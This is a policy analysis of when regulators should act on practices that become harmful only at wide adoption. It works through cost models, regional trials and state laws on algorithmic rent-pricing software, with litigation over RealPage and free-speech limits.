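A hypothetical practice has a 20% chance of being harmful at near-universal adoption. If it is harmful, it does $60 million a year in net harm. If it is harmless, it brings $10 million a year in benefits. A regulator who waits until nearly every firm has adopted the practice will learn which is true, but firms will then need three years to unwind it. The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × $60 million × 3, or $36 million.

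A ban prevents that harm but forgoes $10 million a year if the practice is harmless. Since the chance of this is 80%, the expected cost of the ban is $8 million a year. It reaches $36 million after four and a half years, so the ban is the better choice only if the regulator can find out by then whether it is needed, and lift it if not. The general formula is

longest worthwhile ban = (p × H × U) / ((1 − p) × B)

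where p is the chance of harm, H the net harm per year, U the years needed to unwind the practice, and B the yearly benefit if it is harmless. Changing only the chance of harm has a large effect:

| Chance of harm | Expected cost of waiting ($ million) | Expected cost of a ban per year ($ million) | Longest worthwhile ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 11 months |
| 10% | 18 | 9 | 2 years |
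| 20% | 36 | 8 | 4.5 years |
| 40% | 72 | 6 | 12 years |

Two officials who disagree only about the chance of harm could reach opposite conclusions about a three-year ban, and before the practice is adopted there is little data to settle the disagreement.

The example assumes that the harm stays at $60 million a year until the unwinding ends. If it fell steadily to zero over the three years, waiting would cost $18 million and the longest worthwhile ban would be 27 months. The example also assumes that the harm is obvious at saturation. If proving it took another two years, the harm would last five years, waiting would cost $60 million, and the longest worthwhile ban would be seven and a half years.

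Other simplifications matter less or are harder to quantify. The calculation leaves out the harm done while adoption is spreading and any benefits a harmful practice brings while few firms use it. It assumes that firms obey the ban, and it overstates the ban's early cost because few firms would have adopted the practice in the first year. It also gives a dollar the same weight whether a tenant or a landlord loses it, and whether the loss comes this year or in ten years.

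### A ban can stop the evidence that would end it

A complete ban prevents anyone from observing what happens when most firms use a practice, so it can stay in place because there is no evidence that it is unnecessary. In the example, the ban's expected cost would reach $80 million after ten years, more than twice the cost of waiting. Economists who study when to regulate AI reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

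Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology simply as time passes. If the technology is dangerous, a disaster will reveal this at some random moment, so each year without one makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. Some industries that have adopted the technology before a disaster will be unable to give it up. The best course is to adopt it slowly at first and speed up only once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. When a disaster would be very damaging, a faster-improving technology should usually spread more slowly, because its greater capabilities would also do more damage. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, though people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is in full use.

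Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful as equal to the share of the market that has adopted it. Suppose full adoption brings benefits of $10 million a year but has a 20% chance of also doing $70 million of damage a year. Adopting the technology everywhere for one year loses $4 million on average. But by the end of that year everyone knows whether it is harmful, and there is an 80% chance that firms can keep using it and gain $10 million the next year. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, that chance is worth $7.2 million, so adoption gains $3.2 million overall.

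Under these assumptions, immediate full adoption is better than a ban as long as the chance of harm is below about 24%. (This figure comes from the payoffs in the model, because Gans's printed formula for the limit has a sign error.) The result depends on firms being able to abandon the technology at once. If they could never abandon it, full adoption would lose $7.6 million over the two years, and no lower level of adoption would be worthwhile either. With a 15% chance of harm, it would be best to let about half the market adopt at first, which would give a reasonable chance of discovering the harm while limiting the irreversible damage.

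Gans also notes that laboratory tests can reveal a technology's direct effects but not the effects that appear as people adjust to it. Adoption-dependent harm comes largely from these adjustments, so Gans's assumption about learning fits it better than Acemoglu and Lensman's. But in Gans's model, both the damage and the chance of noticing it rise in proportion to adoption. If harm instead grows with the square of adoption, letting half the market adopt does only a quarter of the damage of full adoption, but it also produces weaker evidence. If harm starts at 60% adoption, an experiment at 50% would detect no harm and give false reassurance.

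### Trials, caps, sunset clauses and simulations

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments instead of a pause in AI development. When harm depends on wide adoption, an experiment should cover few places but include a large share of the firms in each. If 10% of landlords in every city are allowed to use a pricing program, each city suffers about 1% of the harm it would suffer if all landlords used it, which is too little to detect. If all landlords in a tenth of the cities are allowed to use it, the number of users is about the same, but the full harm appears in the trial cities and investigators can compare them with the rest.

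In the earlier example, a trial of this kind would also cost less than waiting. Suppose cities with a tenth of the market allow the practice for two years while the others ban it. If the practice is harmful, the trial cities lose $6 million a year over the two-year trial and three years of unwinding, for a total of $30 million. If it is harmless, the other cities give up $9 million a year for two years, or $18 million. Weighted by the probability of each case, the expected loss is $20.4 million, compared with $36 million for waiting. The trial remains cheaper if it produces a clear result within about 3.9 years.

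Economists have run trials like this. In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues offered young French jobseekers help finding work, and varied the share who were offered it between areas. The help improved participants' chances partly at the expense of jobseekers who did not get it. A trial that offered help to the same share everywhere could have missed this effect.

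A trial can still mislead if it is too short, as a six-month trial at the German petrol stations would have been, or if a supplier keeps its recommended prices low until the trial ends. The trial areas must also be separate markets. Rental housing in different cities roughly meets this condition, but shares do not because they have nearly the same price everywhere.

Where regional trials are impractical, a regulator can let adoption grow in stages. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm expanding a technology whose dangers become clearer over time and as use expands. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. They prove that a cap on expansion in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns, gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm knows and however its interests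 differ from society's. Society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the expansion itself using only its own information, even if the firm expands more slowly than the cap allows.

The regulator would also still want to follow this policy later, even if it had not committed to it in advance. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about quotas that the regulator tightens or relaxes as its beliefs change.

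If harm accelerates as adoption grows, capping adoption at 10%, 20% and 40% would reveal 1%, 4% and 16% of the eventual harm, and most firms would still have their old methods to return to. If harm appears only above a threshold, caps would not reveal it until adoption crossed that threshold. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also has only one firm deciding how far to expand. In a market with 100 firms, the regulator would have to decide which of them may adopt first. A lottery would be fair and would give investigators comparable groups of users and non-users, although the practice may affect non-users too.

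A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, limits how long an unnecessary ban can last, but it does not produce evidence. In the example, a four-year ban has an expected cost of $32 million. If nobody learns anything in that time and the ban expires, the practice spreads anyway and society also faces the $36 million expected cost of waiting. The total is $68 million, much more than if the practice had never been banned. A sunset clause therefore works best when a trial will finish before the law expires.

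Simulations avoid these drawbacks because no real firm has to adopt the practice, and they can also test a proposed rule. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn to exploit regulations, and finds that they operate closer to the legal limit when they can easily calculate what a rule permits. A simulated regulator that learned from experience reduced harm but changed its rules more than any other simulated regulator. The paper describes conditions sufficient to produce these results, but does not predict that real markets will behave the same way. A simulation can therefore help a regulator decide what to test, but it is weak grounds for imposing or lifting a ban.

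A regulator that decides to wait can also make the practice easier to reverse. Gans suggests funding a variety of AI designs, so that firms can switch to another if the dominant design proves harmful. The regulator could also require firms to keep their old methods in working order. If this cut the unwinding time from three years to one, the expected cost of waiting would fall from $36 million to $12 million, and no ban longer than 18 months would be worthwhile.

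### The case for waiting

*Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?* (Gardner and Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that pricing software mostly makes markets work better. Accurate prices help prevent shortages, direct goods to the people who value them most and show companies where to invest. Small companies can rent software they could not afford to develop, which helps them compete with large ones. A ban on rented software could therefore protect the largest companies, which can build their own.

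Gardner and Londoño also consider existing antitrust law adequate, citing the two hotel cases and RealPage's settlement, which limits its use of landlords' private data. They accept that a settlement binds only the parties and that a later administration might take a different view. They give little weight to laboratory evidence of collusion between algorithms, because that collusion depended on there being few competitors and no new entrants. Letting new firms enter at random disrupted collusion the most. They would rather make markets easier to enter, for instance by relaxing the zoning laws that limit new housing.

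*Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (Terziev and Gulker, 2026), from the Reason Foundation, another libertarian think tank, objects to vague laws that differ from place to place, because software companies and landlords cannot tell what is legal. Terziev and Gulker accept targeted regulation because they think the software's effect depends on its data and goals. Legal uncertainty can also discourage useful products. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

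Courts have a similar reason to be cautious. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that courts should condemn a type of agreement outright only after "considerable experience" with it. But if a practice does harm only when widely adopted, courts can't gain that experience until it has spread.

The claim that existing law is enough is less convincing for programs that learn to avoid undercutting each other without any agreement. The German study suggests that this problem also occurs outside laboratories. But the study found that margins rose in markets with two or three stations, which supports Gardner and Londoño's point that the danger is greatest where there are few competitors.

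### The case for acting early

Supporters of early rules reply that waiting is also a policy, and that the resulting harm falls on people who did not choose the technology. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers have little reason to prevent harm that is spread across society, because they do not bear the consequences. AI systems can also gain abilities suddenly as they grow, and new harms can appear just as suddenly, so a good record so far offers limited reassurance. Kolt wants regulators to prepare for rare but extreme harm from the wide adoption of unsafe AI, partly by experimenting with different forms of regulation.

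Economic models support the claim about incentives. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms can adopt a dangerous technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles conclude in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that an unregulated market is unlikely to manage AI's risks in the way that is best for society.

Kolt describes how Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT before the harm had been measured. It imposed the ban within a week of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A single wrong answer does little harm, but ChatGPT produced more plausible wrong answers than the site could check. Stack Overflow could act quickly because one company ran the site and could lift the ban at any time. A legislature usually takes longer to pass or repeal a law.

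In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin propose regulating AI as a technology, starting with research and development, instead of waiting to regulate each use. They say they are not arguing against technology, because AI's benefits may be enormous. But nobody yet knows how large the benefits or the risks are, and they expect that without safeguards the benefits will either not appear or go to a few people while everyone else bears the risks. They recommend precaution partly because the worst possible outcomes include human extinction.

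That reasoning is most persuasive when the possible harm is extreme. If the chance of harm in the earlier example were only 1% but the net harm were $6 billion a year, waiting would cost an expected $180 million, so a ban of up to 18 years would be worthwhile. With the original harm of $60 million a year, a 1% chance would justify a ban of only about two months. High rents are a serious problem for tenants but not a catastrophe, so regulating pricing software early requires better evidence that harm is likely.

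### When an early rule is justified

The cost comparison suggests that a preemptive rule makes sense only if the regulator has a specific reason to expect harm at wide adoption, such as evidence from a similar market, because a small chance of moderate harm justifies only a very short ban. The practice must also be likely to spread faster than investigators can detect the harm and firms can reverse it, and existing law must be unlikely to prevent the harm or compensate its victims. Little should be lost by imposing the rule if the practice turns out to be harmless, and the regulator should have a way to learn whether the rule is needed without allowing nationwide adoption.

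A narrow rule meets these conditions more easily than a ban. Suppose a rule against one feature of the software prevents only half the harm but costs just $1 million a year if the software is harmless. Its expected saving is $18 million and its expected cost is $0.8 million a year, so it would be worthwhile for up to 22.5 years. The regulator would have far longer to gather evidence than the 4.5 years a complete ban allows.

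Calder-Wang and Kim have already estimated the harm from pricing software in the rental market, so a preemptive rule would be for markets that similar software is only now entering. The German and American studies suggest that harm is reasonably likely there if few sellers compete locally or many use the same program. A supplier may be able to change its program within months, but detecting the harm can take years. If detection takes three years and reversal takes six months, the expected cost of waiting in the example is $42 million. This supports an early rule against features known to weaken competition, with a few cities exempt so that investigators can test whether the rule is needed. A ban on all pricing software is harder to justify because it would also give up benefits such as the faster rent cuts of 2009.

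The case for an early ban on shared hiring models is weak, because nobody knows how many of the repeated rejections are mistakes. Regulators mainly lack data, so an early rule that made vendors keep records and let officials test their models could be worthwhile, and little would be lost if the models prove harmless. Stronger limits are easier to justify where the number of places is not fixed, as with bank accounts.

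Waiting for proof is most dangerous in trading, because the proof may be a crash that is over before anyone can respond. But a ban on firms using similar AI would be hard to lift, since regulators can't run regional trials and years of calm show little. Regulators can instead limit the damage from any shared mistake, whether people or AI make it. Limits on borrowing, for example, would reduce forced sales even if AI never caused a crash. Regulators can also require firms to stress-test their systems jointly now, while AI does little trading on its own.

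## Choosing what the rule forbids

Rules on pricing software vary more in what they forbid than rules on other AI practices of this kind. New York forbids rent software that draws on several owners' data. California forbids shared pricing software only where there is an agreement or coercion. New Jersey, Connecticut and a federal settlement restrict the use of rivals' private data. Some scholars would regulate how the software works.

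In the earlier town, twenty landlords each own 4% of the 100,000 apartments, and all can license the same pricing program. Suppose the program collects rivals' advertised rents from listing websites and pools its users' private lease records. It fills empty apartments sooner, which is worth $10 a month to each user's tenants. Analysing the landlord's own records provides $6 of this, and the advertised rents provide the other $4.

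If only one landlord uses the program, its reactions to advertised rents raise that landlord's rents by $2 a month, but each tenant still gains $8 overall. If all twenty use it, rents rise by $40, with $15 from those reactions and $25 from the pooled records, and each tenant loses $30 overall.

### New York's ban on combining owners' data

New York's law, S7882, took effect in December 2025. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines software as performing a "coordinating function" if it collects past or current rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two separate owners or managers, processes that information, and recommends rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms. A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on such recommendations. A supplier breaks it by knowingly or recklessly helping landlords agree not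 to compete, for instance by licensing them such software. The law exempts software that sets rent limits under rent regulation or affordable housing programs.

Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) points out that the law treats a single landlord's use of the software as an unlawful agreement. The state therefore does not have to show that rents rose or that landlords agreed with one another, which was the main difficulty in the hotel cases. RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) says that a violation is a felony, with fines of up to $1 million for a company, and up to $100,000 and four years in prison for a person.

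The law applies no matter how many owners use the software. Its "two or more" refers to the owners whose data the software collects, whether or not they use it themselves. Even the only user in town therefore breaks the law by following a program that collects two rivals' advertised rents. The law makes no exception for public data and treats old and current data alike, although courts have generally considered old data less likely to harm competition (Multifamily Dive, 2026).

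When all twenty landlords use the program, the law removes the whole $40. They can still use software that analyses only their own records, so tenants keep $6 of the benefit if a supplier offers such a version. The law does not cover a manager who reads rivals' advertisements and matches their rents by hand, or a program that learns from one landlord's own results that cutting rents doesn't pay.

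Most of the harmless conduct the law catches is by small landlords. According to RealPage, one of the bill's sponsors conceded in debate that the law may cover a small landlord who asks ChatGPT to analyse rents on the property website Zillow, and that this landlord is not colluding with anyone. RealPage also says the law would cover the owner of one apartment who averages local rents in a spreadsheet, but this is less convincing because an average is not obviously a recommendation.

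### California's test of agreement or coercion

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every kind of product. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), it defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, shared by at least two users, that draws on competitors' data to suggest or affect prices or other commercial terms. That data can be public, as it can under New York's law.

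However, using such an algorithm does not by itself break the law. California Business and Professions Code § 16729 (2026) prohibits using or distributing one as part of a contract or conspiracy that unlawfully restrains trade. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommended prices. A town's only user therefore obeys the law, and so do twenty landlords who each chose the program independently, even if rents have risen by $40.

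Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that AB 325 may forbid little that California's existing competition statute, the Cartwright Act, did not already forbid. According to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, the law also has no effect on a firm that builds its own pricing program. It therefore does not cover self-built programs that learn to avoid undercutting one another, as may have happened at German petrol stations.

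The ban on coercion could still matter, because it does not depend on an agreement between landlords. But the law does not define "coerce". A supplier that cancels the licence of any landlord who rejects its recommendations would probably be coercing them. Requiring landlords to explain each departure in writing, as New Jersey alleges RealPage did, is a less clear case.

AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case. A complaint under the Cartwright Act no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms. More plaintiffs should therefore get far enough to demand internal documents, which are often the best evidence of an agreement. They still have to prove the agreement to win, and some firms that did nothing wrong will pay for a longer lawsuit.

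### Limits on rivals' private data

RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department is narrower. The company's software may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only once the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025).

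States have begun to write similar limits into law. Connecticut prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that relies on competitors' private data. The maximum fines are $100,000 for an individual and $1 million for a business, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut Passes State Antitrust Statute* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* explains that Connecticut exempts reports that only publish combined figures for existing rents and don't recommend future ones. Landlords can therefore still learn the average rent in their city. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), several US cities have adopted ordinances since 2024, and Philadelphia's also covers only non-public data and lets tenants sue for three times their losses.

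New Jersey followed in July 2026 with the Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act. It will take effect on 1 July 2027 and makes New Jersey the fourth state to regulate rent-setting software expressly, according to DLA Piper's *From rent to retail* (2026). The Act forbids landlords to use software that processes competitors' non-public leasing information to set or recommend rents, and forbids suppliers to use such software to coordinate landlords' prices, according to Day Pitney's *New Jersey Enacts FAIR Act to Prohibit Algorithmic Rent-Setting Practices* (2026). This is narrower than one sponsor's claim, in the New Jersey Governor's Office announcement, that the Act "bans the use of rent-setting algorithms".

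In the example, this kind of rule doesn't hurt the tenants of a landlord who is the program's only user, because the program has no other local landlord's records to pool. The rule restricts more as more landlords contribute data, so it adjusts to adoption without specifying an adoption rate. If all twenty landlords use the program, the rule removes the $25 that comes from pooled records but leaves the $15 that comes from reacting to advertised rents.

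How well the rule works depends on whether suppliers can do the same thing with public data. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated business power, told Michigan Public (2025) that the settlement was full of loopholes and that RealPage could keep influencing rents with public information. RealPage says in its New York lawsuit that its current software uses no private competitor data to recommend rents and cannot be used to coordinate. The German evidence supports Hepner's general point, since margins rose there even though every petrol station's prices were public. But petrol stations post the price every driver pays, while advertised rents can leave out discounts and don't show how many apartments are empty. A supplier without private records would therefore know less about how rivals are doing.

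New York's law forbids software that the federal settlement allows. This is the main practical difference between the two, and RealPage complains about it in its lawsuit. A state that believes public data are enough for coordination needs New York's wording, while one that thinks the danger comes from secret data can use New Jersey's and let landlords keep more of the software.

### Rules about speed, inputs and design

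All of these laws deal with shared data or agreements. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), the economist Alexander MacKay and the law professor Samuel Weinstein argued that pricing software can raise prices even without collusion. They proposed rules about what a firm's own software may do. One would limit how often firms change their prices, and another would bar pricing programs from relying on rivals' prices.

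In the earlier example with two firms, one firm's fast software lifted both prices above the competitive $100. If both firms have to set their prices at the same moment once a day, neither can see the other's price before setting its own, and both go back to $100. A limit on when firms may change prices can therefore prevent harm that begins with the first adopter.

Such a limit also has drawbacks. A landlord who can change rents only once a month may leave an apartment empty for weeks after demand falls. Since 2011, Austria has reduced this problem for petrol by letting stations cut prices at any time but raise them only once a day, at noon. But a seller who cannot raise the price again until the next day has a reason to start high.

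The rule also doesn't stop firms from learning to raise prices together slowly. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, must set one price for the whole of the next day, and the government publishes every price. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found in 2019 that the stations still learned to coordinate. BP led with regular price increases, the others followed, and margins rose. The limit on price changes may suit rents particularly badly, since Calder-Wang and Kim doubt that RealPage's software reacts to rivals according to a fixed rule.

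Forbidding programs to use rivals' prices addresses the reaction directly. For the twenty landlords, this rule has about the same effect as New York's law, but it could apply to any product. It would also forbid useful programs, such as one that lets a new shop undercut the largest retailer by 2% on everything. A regulator can check for violations by feeding the program invented prices for rivals and seeing whether the price it sets changes, much as Harrington proposed for self-teaching programs.

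Passing that test does not guarantee competitive prices. In simulations published in 2021, Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai studied programs that had no access to their rivals' prices and learned only from their own sales. When sales were easy to predict, the programs gradually began testing high prices at the same time, and low prices at the same time. Each program estimated that raising its price lost few customers, because its rival's price had gone up too, and both settled on prices above the competitive level.

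A rule could also govern what a supplier designs its program to achieve. In Harrington's model of coordinated adoption, prices rise because the supplier maximises the joint profit of its users. The rule would require the supplier to advise each landlord as if none of the others were customers. An inspector could run the program twice on the same market, marking a neighbouring building first as a customer's and then as a non-customer's, and compare the two recommendations. The rule changes nothing for the sole user, but it stops the program from coordinating the twenty landlords' rents, whether it uses private or public data.

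The inspector's test would miss some problems. If the program has estimated tenants' sensitivity to rent from months when many buildings raised rents together, it will recommend rents that are too high, regardless of who owns the building next door. The regulator would also have to check how the supplier made its estimates, which requires skilled staff and access to the code. New York's officials, by contrast, only need to know which data the software collected and whether it recommended a rent.

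### What each rule does to one landlord and to twenty

The table gives each tenant's monthly gain or loss from the program, which is the benefit minus the extra rent. It assumes that the supplier offers a version using only the landlord's own records if the law requires it. It also assumes that a monthly limit on rent changes halves the $10 benefit and removes the extra rent that comes from reacting to rivals.

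| Rule | One landlord uses the program | All twenty use it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | +$8 | −$30 |
| New York: no combining of owners' data | +$6 | +$6 |
| California: no agreement or coercion | +$8 | −$30, unless someone proves agreement or coercion |
| No private data from rivals | +$8 | −$5, or −$30 if public data are enough to coordinate |
| Rents may change only once a month | +$5 | −$20 |
| No use of rivals' prices | +$6 | +$6 |
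| Supplier must advise each landlord separately | +$8 | −$5 |

When only one company uses the practice, New York's rule costs its 4,000 tenants a total of $8,000 a month, but with twenty users the rule leaves 80,000 tenants a total of $2.88 million a month better off than they would be with no rule. On these figures, it is easily the best choice for a market where the harm is known.

The choice is harder before anyone has measured the harm, because the program might not raise rents at all. If it doesn't, and all twenty landlords would use it, New York's rule would cost each tenant $4 a month, or $320,000 across the town, while the private-data rule would cost nothing. If the program is harmful, New York's rule leaves each tenant $11 a month better off than the private-data rule does. New York's rule is therefore better only if the chance of harm is above about 27%. If a supplier can coordinate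 rents with public data alone, the $11 benefit rises to $36 and the threshold falls to 10%. A regulator could learn a lot by testing whether public data are enough before choosing a rule.

Some officials don't want to risk losing the benefits. RealPage's brief quotes Colorado's governor, who in 2025 vetoed a bill on rent software because it might have taken away a tool for identifying vacancies. If New York's suppliers don't offer a version that uses only the landlord's own records, tenants there lose the whole $10.

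Studies of the new laws will eventually provide better figures than these, but not soon. The oldest city bans date only from 2024, and many leases last a year. The effect of a ban will also be hard to separate from that of the settlement, which made RealPage change its software nationwide. New Jersey's long delay could help, because researchers have until July 2027 to record rents and software use in its towns and can then compare them with similar towns in states that have no such law.

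Other 2026 laws on algorithmic pricing mostly deal with a different problem. Maryland, for example, restricted how large food shops and delivery services use personal data and changing prices. A shop can charge one customer more than another whether or not its competitors use the same software.

### When a recommended rent counts as speech

In the United States, a rule against pricing advice can conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. RealPage sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, in November 2025, arguing that S7882 punishes the company for giving lawful advice. It asked the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass and that requires the state to prove the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

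James answered in January 2026 that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much more than a competitive market would allow. RealPage argued that the law was unnecessary because price fixing was already illegal and New York could lower rents by allowing more housing. It also said its software covered only a very small fraction of New York's apartments. The sponsor in the state Assembly had conceded that nobody had been proven guilty of using software to collude on rents in New York. The attorney general's office had also investigated RealPage in 2022 and 2023 and taken no action. RealPage was defending its business, but the state still had to answer these arguments.

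On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision that forbids landlords from setting rents based on such software. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws* (Devlin, 2026) explains that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech, even though software generates them. A law restricting commercial speech must pass intermediate scrutiny, which means it must directly advance a substantial state interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Caproni held that the provision would probably fail this test, but called the decision a "close call". She found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*.

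The ruling is preliminary and blocks only part of the law. New York asked Caproni in October to reconsider it (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*), and RealPage has since urged her to stand by it (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). RealPage has also challenged Berkeley's ordinance on free-speech grounds. A federal judge in California declined to block that ordinance immediately at a hearing in April 2025, saying she needed to know more about how the software works (Bloomberg Law, *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley's AI Rent Pricing Ban*, 2025).

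New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, challenged the law, arguing that it forced shops to speak. In *National Retail Federation v. James*, a federal court in Manhattan dismissed the challenge on 8 October 2025, holding that the federation had not plausibly alleged a violation of the First Amendment (Clark Hill, *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*). Courts are more lenient towards laws that require a business to state a plain fact about what it sells than towards laws that forbid it to say something. The required statement generally has to be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and not too burdensome.

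Courts do not always review a rule leniently just because it is called a disclosure rule. New York City required food-delivery platforms to give restaurants information about the customers who ordered from them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, did not treat this as an ordinary disclosure about the platforms' own service. It applied intermediate scrutiny, and the law failed that test. A rule that required pricing suppliers to give their data to other businesses might face the same difficulty.

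### Free speech and rules adopted early

Intermediate scrutiny is a particular problem for a preemptive rule, because the state needs evidence that the harm is real. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants approaching potential clients in person. Florida said the ban prevented fraud and protected accountants' independence, but it had no studies to support this, and the Court ruled that speculation was not enough. RealPage argues that few landlords in New York use the software and that nobody has proved any harm there. The same would be true of almost any market where a regulator acts early. A restriction on speech is therefore hardest to defend before most firms have adopted a practice, which is also the best time to act.

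Lawmakers may not have to wait for local harm before they act. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims. The Court relied on a study of public complaints, and noted that states may also use evidence from other places. A state could therefore cite Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates from other cities, or a trial in a few of its own cities. It would need to explain why its market is similar, and evidence about apartments would be weaker support for a rule about hotel rooms.

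A narrower rule also needs less evidence to justify it, because it restricts less speech. New Jersey's law lets suppliers give any advice they can base on public information, and it would not affect the small landlord with ChatGPT. That should make it easier to defend than New York's, although a supplier could still argue that the state should enforce competition law instead.

Lawmakers could also regulate the price instead of the advice. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Supreme Court said that a New York law about how shops describe credit-card surcharges regulated speech, but that an ordinary law about how much a shop may charge regulates conduct. RealPage complains that S7882 forbids advice without limiting what landlords do. A rule that rents may rise only once a month would limit what they do, and any effect on speech would be incidental. In the example, though,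 that rule is much less effective than S7882.

Requiring disclosure is probably the safest option legally, but it does little about harm that depends on adoption. Suppose every landlord who used the program had to say so in their advertisements. A tenant who objected could easily rent elsewhere if only one landlord used it, but if twenty did, four advertisements in five would carry the notice, and tenants would know why rents were high but have few alternatives. The notices would still help a regulator measure adoption.

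### Varied models and human review

In hiring and trading, the harm comes mainly from shared mistakes, so the rules have to make decisions less alike. They could, for example, limit the share of a market that any one model may serve.

In the earlier example, ten employers share a hiring model that wrongly rejects the same 20,000 of 100,000 qualified applicants. Suppose a diversity rule makes five employers switch to a second model. If the second model is equally accurate and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, the number of qualified applicants rejected by all ten employers falls to 12,000, and the total number of wrongful rejections stays at 200,000.

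But a model may be popular because it is more accurate. If the second model wrongly rejects 30%, about 15,200 people are still rejected everywhere, and the total number of wrongful rejections rises to 250,000. The rule then causes about ten extra wrongful rejections for each person it saves from being rejected everywhere. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse ten rejections are than nine. For most job seekers the difference is large, because they need only one offer.

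The rule also needs a definition of "different". Two vendors may build their products on the same language model, and even models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. If the rule only counted brands, employers could comply without helping applicants. A better rule would limit how strongly the models' errors may correlate and have an independent laboratory test every vendor's model on the same applications. Testing would add costs for small vendors, and some might leave the market, which would reduce variety again.

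Human review can help applicants without forcing employers to give up the best model. Suppose all ten employers keep it, but each has a person re-read a random tenth of the rejected applications without seeing the model's score. If the reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes they see, each employer reverses 8% of its wrongful rejections. A person wrongly rejected by all ten then has a 0.92^10, or about 43%, chance of staying shut out, so the number shut out falls from 20,000 to about 8,700. An employer that rejects 60,000 applications would have to re-read 6,000 of them, which takes 500 hours at five minutes each.

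These figures depend on reviewers judging independently. The researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people generally cannot provide the oversight those policies expect. They tend to defer to the algorithm or override it at the wrong times. A person who merely approves a list of rejections adds cost and little else. The same is true of rents, where managers already review RealPage's recommendations and reportedly accept most of them.

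For trading, a regulator could limit how many funds rely on the same AI. In the market described earlier, 80 funds used one system, and the price fell by $13 when it misread a harmless announcement. If no system could serve more than 20 funds, one system's mistake would lower the price by only $2. Mistakes would be more frequent, though. If four systems each made one every ten years, the price would fall by $2 four times a decade instead of by $13 once. The limit would not help if all four systems used the same news feed and the feed was wrong, so the rule would have to cover data suppliers too.

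The regulator could instead require a person to approve any unusually large sale. If the managers of 72 of the 80 funds recognised that the announcement was harmless, only eight funds would sell, and the price would fall by 80 cents. The rule would have to apply to every fund, because a fund that waited for approval while others sold would get a worse price. It would also delay sales when the bad news is true, and anyone who bought shares during the delay would pay too much.

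## Setting the adoption level at which duties begin

A legislature that cannot tell whether a practice will become harmful can pass a rule now that takes effect only if adoption reaches a stated level. Passing the rule later would be harder once most firms depended on the practice.

Delaying a duty until a practice reaches a set level of adoption helps only if the duty would burden early users who do no harm. New York's rent law could benefit from such a threshold, but a rule against pooling rivals' private data doesn't need one, because it places almost no burden on a sole user.

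### Triggers in existing law

The closest model comes from European competition law, which exempts most agreements between suppliers and their customers if neither side has more than 30% of its market. Article 7 of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/720* (2022) lets the Commission lift this exemption across a market when similar restrictions cover more than 50% of it. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2022), officials add up every network of contracts whose restrictions have similar effects, so the trigger measures how far the whole market has converged. If five breweries each tie 11% of a country's pubs to their beer, the total is 55%, though each brewery is well below 30%.

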